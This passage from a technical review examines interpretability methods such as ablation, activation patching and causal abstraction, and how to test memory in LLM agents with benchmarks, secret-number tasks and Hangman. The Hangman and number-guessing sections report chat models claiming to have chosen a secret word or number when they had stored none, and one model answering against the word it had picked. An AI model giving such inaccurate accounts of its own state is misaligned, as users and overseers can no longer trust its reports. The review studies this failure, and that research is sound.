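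Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each head with the main heads working and again with them removed, then ranking the heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. Their ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. However, the tester must already know the main heads to use this method.

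Some apparent self-repair may involve no backup. Suppose one component adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a second subtracts a quarter of whatever the first adds. Together they add 3. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 4, as if another component had made up the difference. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call the second component a counterweight and argue that such components explain self-repair.

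One study varied the strength of the main signal, rather than only removing it, to distinguish counterweights from dormant backups. It used models that judge statements true or false, in which one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect on the answer. The signal's strength, λ, is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it takes the value for the opposite answer. As the signal weakens, a backup's contribution to the answer should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight's contribution, E, should follow a straight line, E(λ) = own + γλ, where "own" is the part that does not depend on the main signal and γ is negative. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two others well.

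Ahmad and colleagues chose these components because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of compensation in one model, Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads one at a time, the backup heads responded more strongly and the suppression from other heads faded.

When designers disable a mechanism that has a backup, the behaviour may survive because the backup can produce the answer without that mechanism. A counterweight is part of the normal computation and cannot produce the answer without the component it opposes.

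### Does the model read the table?

Patching can also test an intended mechanism directly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two small models to turn English requests into database queries. Both began as TinyStories-33M, a language model trained only on short stories. The requests use synonyms for the names of a table and its columns, so the correct query depends on the schema, a statement that gives the actual names. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should become SELECT website FROM backup, where "backup" is the table and "website" is the column. One model saw the schema with every training example, while the other was trained on the same requests and queries without any schemas.

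| Schema in training | Schema in test | Exact match | Field-name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |

Exact match requires the whole query to be right, while field-name accuracy counts the correct table and column names. The second model got 93.5% of the names right without a schema. It presumably learned that "url" usually stands for "website" in this dataset, and would keep writing "website" after someone renamed the column.

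Habibi and colleagues then gave both models 100 pairs of prompts that included a schema. In each pair, the clean prompt had the correct word in the schema and the corrupted prompt had another word in its place. The replacement was a synonym in two of the five categories and an unrelated word in the other three. They measured the model's preference for the correct word by the logit difference and called the change between the two prompts Δ. A model passed an item if it met three rules:

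- **R1, sensitivity:** Δ is at least 0.4, so the word in the schema affects the preference.
- **R2, recovery:** copying the clean activations at that word's position into the corrupted run, at whichever layer works best, recovers at least 90% of Δ.
- **R3, reuse:** the layer that most often achieves this across all items also achieves it for this item.

The model trained with the schema passed 76% of the items, compared with 59% for the model trained without it. Habibi and colleagues take the results as evidence that the first model has a localised, reusable circuit for checking the schema. They argue that their test separates the models better than ordinary accuracy does, since the models differ by only about 5 points in field-name accuracy.

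The pass rates support a much weaker conclusion. Suppose a tester has one of the two models and thinks it equally likely to be either. One pass multiplies the odds that it is the model trained with the schema by 0.76/0.59, or 1.29, which raises the probability from 50% to 56%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.24/0.41, or 0.59. If the items were independent, the tester would need about 47 of them, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right model. With exact match, about 19 queries would be enough, because the two models' scores in their own training formats differ by 21.9 points.

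Most of the difference in pass rates comes from the synonyms. The first model passed 27 of the 40 synonym items and the second passed 14. In two of the three categories with unrelated words, the models differed by one item out of 20. There was only one model of each kind, so another training run might give different rates.

R2 adds very little to R1. The two prompts in a pair differ in only one word of the schema, so before the first layer their activations differ only at that word's position. Copying the clean activations there would make the corrupted run identical to the clean run. After one layer, information about the wrong word has had only one step to spread to other positions, so the patch should still restore nearly everything. Because R2 uses the best layer, an item that passes R1 will probably pass R2 in the earliest layers, whatever the model does with the word afterwards. Layers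 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the first model's passes.

R3 has the same weakness, because an early layer that works for nearly every item will count as a reused circuit. The 89% that Habibi and colleagues cite for the first model covers three layers together, while the 34% they contrast it with covers just the second model's most common layer. If each of the three layers contributed about 30%, the first model would be no more concentrated than the second.

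To find out where a model uses the schema, a tester could patch the activations at the position just before the model writes the column name. Those activations contain no information from the schema until attention moves it there. The first layer where patching begins to restore the right name would show when that information has arrived, and ablating the heads that attend to the schema would show which of them supply it.

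The second model's 59% is also hard to interpret, because every item contained a schema and this model had never seen one. An unfamiliar word in the prompt may shift the model's preferences even if it doesn't use the schema to choose names. The drop in its exact match from 72.1% to 10.4% when it received a schema is ambiguous for the same reason. The model did not benefit from the schema, but the unfamiliar format may have confused it. The field-name accuracy of 83.6% in the table's other column supports this. If each query has two names, as the standard pattern suggests, at most a third of the queries contained a wrong name. Most of the failures would then have some other cause, such as extra text or punctuation.

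The paper's reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. The average difference in Δ between the models is 1.23 logits in the text but 0.93 in the table. For one kind of unrelated word, the figures are 2.35 in the text and 0.77 in the table, and for another they are 1.61 and 2.28. All of them favour the model trained with the schema, but because of the discrepancies it is unclear which replacements affect that model most.

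Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibration on models with known mechanisms, though the first model stayed 10 to 20 points ahead under the other thresholds they tried. A tester would probably learn more from a simpler test, which is to rename a column in the schema to a word that was never a column name in training and see whether the new name appears in the query. This is the same kind of test as changing "cashews" to "sesame" in the cooking assistant's record. Patching would then help show how the new name reaches the output.

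### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can put a model into a state that no real input would cause. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that naturally lie within a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, and a patch takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). Each coordinate is normal on its own, but the resulting point, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods push activations beyond their usual range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unusual activations trigger a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs and that happens to produce the predicted answer.

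Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but certain interventions could activate them. Switching a pathway off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on it. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search on this task relied mainly on the planted pathway. The search favors any direction that produces the predicted answer, and the planted pathway was often easier to find than the model's own.

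Measuring how far the changed activations lay from normal ones did not identify the misleading interventions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the two simplest distance measures scored only 0.21–0.46 on the pronoun task, because the misleading interventions tended to look more normal. Liu and Chen had more success when they kept each neuron in later layers within its range on real inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

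In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. An exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures suggest that pathways of the obvious kind are rare, but the same check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes in which only the combination of neurons was unusual.

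The risk of a misleading success seems greatest when a tester optimises the intervention. Copying a component's whole activation from a similar prompt leaves the tester less to optimise, and is a useful check on any direction found by a search. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen also reduced the share of misleading successes from nearly all to under 5% by penalising interventions that caused unusual activity in later layers.

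### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interchange interventions are part of causal abstraction, a broader theory that defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The network's activations must map to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability and a safeguard against plausible explanations that have nothing to do with how a model works.

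How much protection it provides depends on which maps the tester allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can match any algorithm for its task perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
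- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The basic reason is that a map that can identify the input from the activations can also compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and then set the activations to values that make the network produce the algorithm's output. For instance, the program that looks up sums in a table never carries a digit. But its state contains 57 and 68, so an unrestricted map could compute the carried 1 from those numbers, making it look as if the program had computed it.

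Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models and an algorithm for indirect object identification with one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complex map, interchange intervention accuracy on new sentences reached 100% even for untrained networks with random weights. Linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not do more complicated calculations, came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained.

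The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a tester could learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that it would work on new inputs. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, on judging whether pairs of vectors are equal, even the complex maps stayed near 50% for one of the three algorithms tested. As with powerful probes, a complex map may itself perform the computation that the tester attributes to the model. The remedies are similar too. A tester can choose a simple kind of map in advance, test it on new kinds of input, and repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the match is not evidence of what the model learned.

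Allowing only linear maps also has a drawback, because a network may represent a variable in a form that no linear map can find. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and offer no general rule for choosing the map. When researchers test an intended mechanism, they can at least base the choice on the claim being tested. If the designers intend the column name to reach the output through particular heads, researchers can test that by patching those heads directly, without a map that a search could exploit.

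### Which causal claims the evidence supports

Interventions provide stronger evidence than correlations, but researchers often claim more than an intervention can establish. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

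If certain activations predict refusal, this supports only the claim that a tester can read refusal from them. If the tester then changes those activations and the model refuses more often, this supports the claim that the change caused more refusals on those prompts. This result does not show that the tester has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change would work on new kinds of attack. A tester might also make a counterfactual claim about a single case, such as that a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused it if the activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

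Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about testing some claims about what a model would have done. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a tester can run the same prompt again with the same weights and change one activation. If the tester also removes any randomness in choosing tokens, the second run shows what that change would have done. Their worry is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test this, the tester must know that the edit changed the model's recognition of harm and nothing else.

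They also recommend stating which explanations the available experiments cannot tell apart. In Habibi and colleagues' test, a model that looks up column names in the schema could pass all three rules, but so could a model that is merely disrupted by an unfamiliar word there. The results support the claim that changing a word in the schema changes the models' preferences on many of the 100 pairs. Showing that a model finds column names by reading the schema would require a test in which the two explanations predict different queries, such as one where the tester renames a column.

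## Testing whether a system stores, retrieves and uses a memory

A good memory test, like the test with the renamed column, has a right answer that the system can give only by using the intended mechanism. In a memory test, the mechanism is storing a fact and retrieving it later.

### A task that only the memory can solve

A correct answer may come from the model's weights or from an old conversation that the program pasted into the context. Retrieved records also enter the context, so the tester has to find out how the fact got there.

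Suppose a user tells the cooking assistant in March that her oven runs 35°C hotter than its dial shows. In June, in a new conversation, she asks for a focaccia recipe. If the assistant normally recommends 220°C, it should now tell her to set the dial to 185°C. It can't have learned that number in training, because the tester invented the oven. It is also unlikely to guess the number, whereas it could easily suggest a curry without cashews by chance. The user doesn't mention the faulty oven when she asks for the recipe, so the assistant has to bring up the fact unprompted.

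The tester fills the months in between with enough conversation to push the March exchange out of the context, and saves the full June prompt to confirm that it has gone. Some of the filler should resemble the target. If the user also mentions that her sister's oven runs 15°C too cold, an answer of 235 suggests that the assistant used the sister's record. The tester then repeats the June request with different versions of the store:

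| Version of the store | Dial setting if the assistant uses the record |
|---|---|
| Intact | 185 |
| Removed: the record is gone | 220 |
| Replaced: the record says 20°C instead of 35°C | 200 |
| Corrupted: the record has lost its number | 220, or a question about the oven |
| Delayed: the program withholds the record until the second reply | 220, then 185 |
| Control: an unrelated record is different | 185 |

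If an assistant still answers 185 after the record containing that number is deleted, it must have another source for it. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) automates both the deletion test and its control. For example, it deletes the record "Emma lives in Chicago" and asks where Emma lives. If no other record of her home remains, the system should no longer have an answer. In the control, changing an unrelated record should leave the answer as it was.

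### Removing memories from working agents

A system may recall a fact on request but never act on it. Han and colleagues therefore ask whether every memory design causally improves later behaviour. Researchers can test this by editing an agent's memory while the agent is working.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours exploring a world and recording what they learned in text files. The world starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but an agent can make more by throwing a rock hard enough. The experimenters deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's files. It then built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other goals did not change. The result is persuasive because the original blocks allow exactly two towers. But the experimenters edited only one agent for this test and ran it five times per goal, so they could easily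 have missed small effects on the other goals.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) made a broader comparison, using agents that save notes before the program replaces their context. It split each run into three copies just after the first replacement. One copy kept its notes, one had blank notes, and one received notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. Everything else stayed the same. Blank notes reduced the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and notes from a different task reduced it by 11.5. The agents evidently needed the content of their own notes, not just some text in the file. The notes from a different task may have reduced success slightly less because they still contained useful advice about the environment.

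Comparisons between whole systems are harder to interpret because the systems can differ in many ways besides memory. For example, the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that success on linked tasks fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent that relied only on a long context replaced one that had an active memory.

Deletion can also reveal harmful memories. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) removes one of eight stored shopping procedures and repeats the same 50 shopping sessions with the other seven. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses a similar idea to rank memories by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas most systems rank them by how closely they resemble the question.

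### Facts that a system stores but does not find

A typical memory system measures resemblance with an embedding model, which converts each record and each question into a list of numbers. The program retrieves the records whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for "What am I allergic to?" but poorly when someone with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, because the fact that macarons contain almond flour is in neither the request nor the record.

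*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark of 125 such tasks. Each task has a message stating a personal fact, a direct question asking for that fact, and an indirect question whose answer should change because of it. In 113 tasks, the link between the fact and the indirect question comes from a public source, such as food safety guidance. Experts wrote the other 12 tasks and checked all 125.

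For each task, Li and colleagues inserted the message partway through a 47-session conversation, so the system had to retain the fact through 38 further sessions. They then asked the direct question, followed by the indirect one. For the indirect question, they scored retrieval by whether the fact had reached the model's context, judged without seeing the answer, and separately scored use by whether the answer took the fact into account. As a control, they gave the answering model, GPT-5-mini, the fact and the indirect question together.

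In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a small embedding model and the second is for one that uses eight times as many numbers per text.

| System | Direct question correct (%) | Fact in context for indirect question (%) | Indirect question correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-RAG | 97.6 / 93.6 | 5.6 / 11.2 | 4.8 / 7.2 |
| xMemory | 84.8 / 91.2 | 3.2 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.0 / 76.8 | 2.4 / 6.4 | 3.2 / 6.4 |
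| A-Mem | 99.2 / 100.0 | 2.4 / 12.0 | 6.4 / 9.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 93.6 / 96.0 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 5.6 |
| MemoryOS | 87.2 / 96.8 | 2.4 / 7.2 | 8.0 / 14.4 |
| Simple search of the conversation | 92.0 / 97.6 | 0.8 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 16.0 |
| Control: fact supplied with the question | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |

The systems could answer the direct questions, so they had usually stored the facts, and the control shows that the model usually knew the link. Most failures therefore occurred at the read stage. The larger embedding model brought more facts into the context, but never more than 12%.

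These figures are low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They began with 1,000 candidates and discarded 700 because the fact too closely resembled the question. The benchmark shows what happens when a question gives a search program no cue, but not how often such questions come up in ordinary use.

The scores in the last column probably overstate how often the systems used their memories. With the small embedding model, HippoRAG 2 retrieved the fact in one task but answered 11 correctly, so at least ten of those answers came without the fact, perhaps because the model gave a general warning about allergens. InMind doesn't test an assistant with no memory, which would show how many points such answers add. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't penalise unnecessary warnings, and that using GPT-5-mini as both answerer and judge could bias the scores.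 That bias is unlikely to explain the 68-point gap between the control and the best search.

Retrieval did not always lead to use, either. With the larger embedding model, A-RAG brought the fact into the context in 14 tasks but gave only nine correct answers, so it left the fact unused or misapplied it at least five times.

Li and colleagues then removed the search step. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a user profile of up to 200 lines, and the program included the whole profile in every prompt. This assistant answered 98.4% of the direct questions and 68.8% of the indirect ones. But a profile helps only if it contains the right facts. MemoryOS also keeps one and still scored at most 14.4%. A-RAG could search up to 15 times per question, but more searching didn't solve the problem. To find the allergy, it would have had to identify the possible danger and search for something like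 "nut allergy" before seeing any record of one.

### Four kinds of memory, scored by outcome

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, cover more kinds of memory with their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench. It feeds an agent a long text in pieces, from about 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens in total, before asking questions. Its 2,071 questions test four competencies:

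| Competency | Typical tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate retrieval | Answer questions about documents and long dialogues; choose the next event in a novel | Accuracy |
| Test-time learning | Sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories after seeing labelled examples; recommend films | Accuracy; for films, how many of the right ones appear in the top five |
| Long-range understanding | Summarise a novel; answer questions about detective stories | For summaries, a score that balances precision and completeness; otherwise accuracy |
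| Selective forgetting | Answer from the later of two contradictory facts | Accuracy |

Hu and colleagues tested agents that keep the text in a long context, agents that search a store, and agents that manage their own memory. None mastered all four competencies.

All four scores measure only outcomes. Even the score for accurate retrieval doesn't show whether the right passage reached the context. An agent might choose the next event in a novel correctly because the novel was in its training data. The summary task reduces this risk by changing names in the novels. The forgetting task goes further by giving a true fact first and a false replacement later, then asking for the replacement, so an agent that relies on its training will answer wrongly. But a wrong answer could also mean that the agent never saved the replacement, or that its search found the older fact.

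### How a model retrieves from its context

An agent that keeps everything in a long context has no separate store to search. It relies on attention, and induction heads are the best-known example of how attention can retrieve something. These heads continue sequences that have appeared before. If a text contains the invented name "Zorvik Plenn" and later repeats "Zorvik", they raise the probability of "Plenn". (For simplicity, suppose each word is one token.)

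This process uses two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Plenn" also encodes that "Zorvik" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Zorvik", the induction head in the later layer attends to the position with that information and copies "Plenn" towards the output.

A sequence of random tokens, repeated once, is a good test because the weights cannot contain it. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token in the first copy takes at least 15.6 bits to encode on average. A model with working induction heads needs far fewer bits per token for most of the second copy. Disabling the induction heads should increase the number of bits needed for the second copy but not the first. Disabling the previous-token head should have the same effect, because the induction heads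 then have nothing to match. Disabling random heads serves as a control, as in other ablations.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic disabled induction heads in small models, which made the models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. A one-layer model normally can't form an induction head, because the mechanism needs two steps, but it could once the team changed the architecture to let each attention key include information from the preceding token. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study for both circuits and how abilities emerge during training.

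Matching of this kind may be enough to pass a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the evaluator hides a sentence like "The code for the boathouse is 7316" in a long text and asks for the code. The question repeats words from the sentence, and the sentence often stands out from the text around it. The whole text is also in the context, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can write a fact to a store and keep it there. Many other memory benchmarks also make the needed fact easy to find by matching. Li and colleagues compared InMind with three other benchmarks and found that the needed fact was closer to the question than the distracting material was in all of them except InMind.

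A good needle score is also weak evidence that a model can reason with what it finds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the most active concepts found by the Jacobian lens at every point in a text. Claude's ability to extract facts from passages barely changed, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. To test use as well as retrieval, the tester can add several similar codes to the text and ask a question that requires combining the right one with another fact.

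### Holding an unspoken number

Most memory tests give the system a fact to remember, but some ask it to choose something itself and keep it secret. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a fixed reply confirming that the model had thought of a number, they asked one question, such as "Is it 7?" They asked about each number in 200 separate trials.

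If a model chooses one number in each trial and answers honestly, the probabilities of "Yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1. For example, a model that chose 7 in 60% of trials and 3 in the rest would say "Yes" to 7 with probability 0.6 and to 3 with probability 0.4, and would never say "Yes" to the others. Huang and colleagues compared the measured total with 1.

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which never said "Yes". They answered as if each number, taken alone, was unlikely to be right. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, reached 0.64, and the largest Llama model reached 1.195.

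A total close to 1 does not prove that a model chose a number. A model that has chosen nothing and says "Yes" to each of ten numbers 10% of the time would also score 1. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so its result with ten looks like a coincidence. With less randomness in its choice of tokens, the same model said "Yes" to 7 in about 90% of trials and had a total of 0.985. It could pass this test by consistently favouring 7, but its number would then be easy to guess.

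In a second experiment, the model was asked to secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after an average of 75 questions and finished only 13.5% of games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a lasting internal choice, but their own control weakens that explanation. The model still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it at every step which object it had chosen and gave it the correct rankings, so many of the errors must have come from the comparisons.

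The third experiment is a mathematical trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, sets one aside and rearranges the rest. The last number left should match the one set aside. Models that answered without reasoning succeeded at most 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini 96.7% of the time, because they could write the numbers down in their reasoning before answering.

Together, the experiments suggest that models without hidden reasoning usually don't commit to a number when they say they have thought of one. They seem to work out a plausible answer when the question comes. Information can persist between turns, because a transformer can attend to activations from the earlier text, but the models didn't use those activations to keep a definite choice.

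In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a guessing game with ten candidate numbers. After each turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number it had chosen. GPT-4o named a different number after 43% of turns, even with randomness turned off, although its public answers contained no contradictions. Luo and colleagues call this drift, but a model that had never chosen a number and invented an answer each time would produce the same result.

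### Giving the secret somewhere to stay

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model whose only input is the public conversation can't reliably keep a secret. Suppose the conversation so far shows a five-letter word with A in second place, which fits both TABLE and CANDY, and the player guesses T. The correct answer is yes if the secret word is TABLE and no if it is CANDY. But the model's input is the same in both cases, so its probability of answering yes is the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret.

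The proof assumes that the secret can differ between games with identical conversations. A model that always chose TABLE after the same opening would answer consistently without private memory. The proof therefore rules out only secrets that vary freely, and experiments are needed to show whether models can keep even a fixed secret.

In the experiments, a program played four turns of Hangman with a model and then copied the conversation. In one copy, it asked the model to reveal the word. In the others, it asked about five words, including the revealed one, that fit everything said so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. Four models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families passed 2–12% of games. Adding one of four existing memory systems, which included Mem0 and A-Mem, gave pass rates of 0–14%. When the program instead kept a private note that the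 model rewrote every turn, the models passed 76–100% of games.

The contents of the stores explain the difference. In one game, Mem0 had saved the rules and the letters the user wanted to guess, but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation. Better search could not have fixed this write failure. Private notes gave less consistent results in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The same method scored between 18% and 96% on that task, depending on the model.

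Baldelli and colleagues also tried the game on commercial chat services in November 2025. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all played, then admitted under questioning that they had no stored word. These admissions are weak evidence because the question invited them, but Gemini's summary of its reasoning is better evidence. The summary shows that Gemini chose GALAXY at the start, but when the player guessed A, it reasoned from JUNGLE and said no. Hidden reasoning helps only if the program preserves it for the next turn. When the experimenters kept all the reasoning, the four open models passed 82–98% of Hangman games.

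In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" in the model's activations. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is good evidence that the activations held the choice and that the answer depended on it. It doesn't show that the choice would last through a conversation, since the researchers read it immediately before the reply. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes this kind of information sharing as taking place within a single pass through the layers. To test for longer storage, researchers could swap the choice when the model says it has made one, and then check whether its answers several turns later follow the swap.

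### Finding the stage at fault

When a system fails, the combination of results usually shows which of the five stages failed. The table below assumes that the fact is invented and that the tester can read both the store and the full prompt. Each pattern should hold over repeated runs, because a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

| Pattern of results | What the tester finds | Likely fault |
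|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect questions both fail from the start | The store never contained the fact | Write |
| The direct question succeeds at first and fails later | The record has disappeared or changed | Keep |
| Both questions fail, but succeed when the tester adds the fact to the prompt | The record is in the store but not in the context | Read |
| The direct question succeeds and the indirect one fails | The record reaches the context only for the direct question | Read: the search needs a cue |
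| The direct question succeeds and the indirect one fails | The record is in the context both times | Use, or missing knowledge of the link; stating the link in the prompt distinguishes them |
| Both questions succeed just as often without the record | The answer comes from the weights, another copy or a lucky guess | The test, which does not require the memory |
| The answer keeps the old value after the tester edits the record | The edited record is in the context | Use: the model prefers another source |
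| Answers about a secret choice contradict one another, and a private note fixes this | Nothing had recorded the choice | Write |
| The answer still reflects the fact after a request to delete it | The record or a copy remains | Drop |

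## Testing forgetting by decay, interference and overwriting

When a system recalls a fact at first but not later, at least three processes could be responsible. In decay, the stored information fades as time passes or more text arrives. In interference, the information stays intact, but similar items compete with it at retrieval. In overwriting, further training changes the weights that held it. Ordinary use mixes the three, since a longer conversation usually contains more similar facts as well as more text, so a tester has to vary one factor at a time.

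| Process | What to vary | What to hold fixed | Predicted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Amount of unrelated text between the fact and the question | Number of similar facts; the weights | Accuracy falls with distance, even if nothing in the text resembles the fact |
| Interference | Number of similar facts | Length of the text; positions of the fact and the question; the weights | Accuracy falls as rivals multiply but not when unrelated text takes their place, and wrong answers name the rivals |
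| Overwriting | Amount of later training | The question, asked with an otherwise empty context | Accuracy falls with further training, at a rate that depends on the new material |

### Transformers with fading memory

An ordinary transformer has no built-in decay, because attention can reach any token in the context at full strength. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, added decay to test an old idea from psychology. People quickly forget the exact wording of what they hear, and some psychologists think this helps children learn language by focusing them on nearby words and forcing them to summarise.

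Thamma and Heilbron trained small models with 13.7 million parameters on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In some models they multiplied each attention weight by a retention value, B, which depends only on d, the number of tokens back to the earlier token:

B(d) = 1, if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1)/(n − E))^(1/(eα)), if E ≤ d < n

Here n is the length of the context window, e is about 2.718, α sets how strong the decay is, and E is the length of a buffer in which retention is perfect. For example, if n is 256, α is 2 and E is 10, a token 9 positions back keeps its full weight. A token 10 back keeps 64% of its weight, one 20 back keeps 44%, and one 100 back keeps 17%.

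Decay alone made the models worse at predicting text, and stronger decay did more harm. Their completions contained many spelling errors, which suggests that decay weakened the links between tokens of the same word. People keep a brief, almost perfect trace of the last few words they heard, so Thamma and Heilbron added a buffer of five or ten tokens, about three to seven words. The models with decay then predicted text better than ordinary ones. In ten pairs of runs, each pair with the same starting weights and training order, decay alone raised the average loss by 0.0073, while decay with a ten-token buffer lowered it by 0.0135, or about 0.02 bits per token. The improvement was slightly larger with 100 million words of training text.

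These gains are tiny, about as large as the difference between two runs of the same model with different random seeds, but they are convincing because they recurred across the paired runs and many settings of the decay and the buffer. Grammar improved more clearly. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, rose by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller training set and 2.3 points with the larger one. Much of the improvement was in areas such as subject–verb agreement, which depend on words that are fairly close together.

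Thamma and Heilbron then used the models to predict how long people take to read each word. People slow down at words they don't expect, so a model's probabilities usually help predict reading times. The fading models predicted them less well than the ordinary ones, both for 181 people who pressed a button to see each word and for 10 people whose eye movements researchers had recorded. Earlier studies had attributed similar mismatches to models training on far more text than people read, or memorising rare words and so predicting them too well. Neither explanation fits here, because the amount of training text was realistic and the models did not systematically underestimate how long people spend on rare words, although the errors were concentrated on those words.

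Together, the two results give little reason to think that the model forgets as people do. The model's better prediction shows that a preference for nearby words suits this kind of text. The simplest explanation, according to Thamma and Heilbron, is that most grammatical links are short and a model trained on little data benefits from having that built in. A mechanism quite unlike human forgetting could bring the same benefit. The reading times show that the model's predictions became less like people's, possibly because its retention of a word depends only on the word's distance, whereas people remember some words much longer than others.

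But neither result measures what the model has forgotten. The information may survive, as it may in a recurrent model with built-in decay, because each of the model's six layers can pass it nine tokens forward inside the ten-token buffer. Together, the layers could carry a name 54 tokens with no loss from the decay. A more direct test would place an invented sentence at different distances from a question, with unrelated text in between, and ask separately about the sentence's wording and its meaning. People forget the wording much sooner than the meaning. If the model forgot both at the same rate, or forgot neither, it would not be forgetting as people do.

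### Competition from old values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, used streams of updates to test for what psychologists call proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts memory for later material. In their short example, "visual art" is first Braque, then Pollock, Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to "tools" and "landform" mixed in. The model has to give the latest value of each category, which for visual art is "seascape". The main experiment used 46 categories with 3 to 400 updates each.

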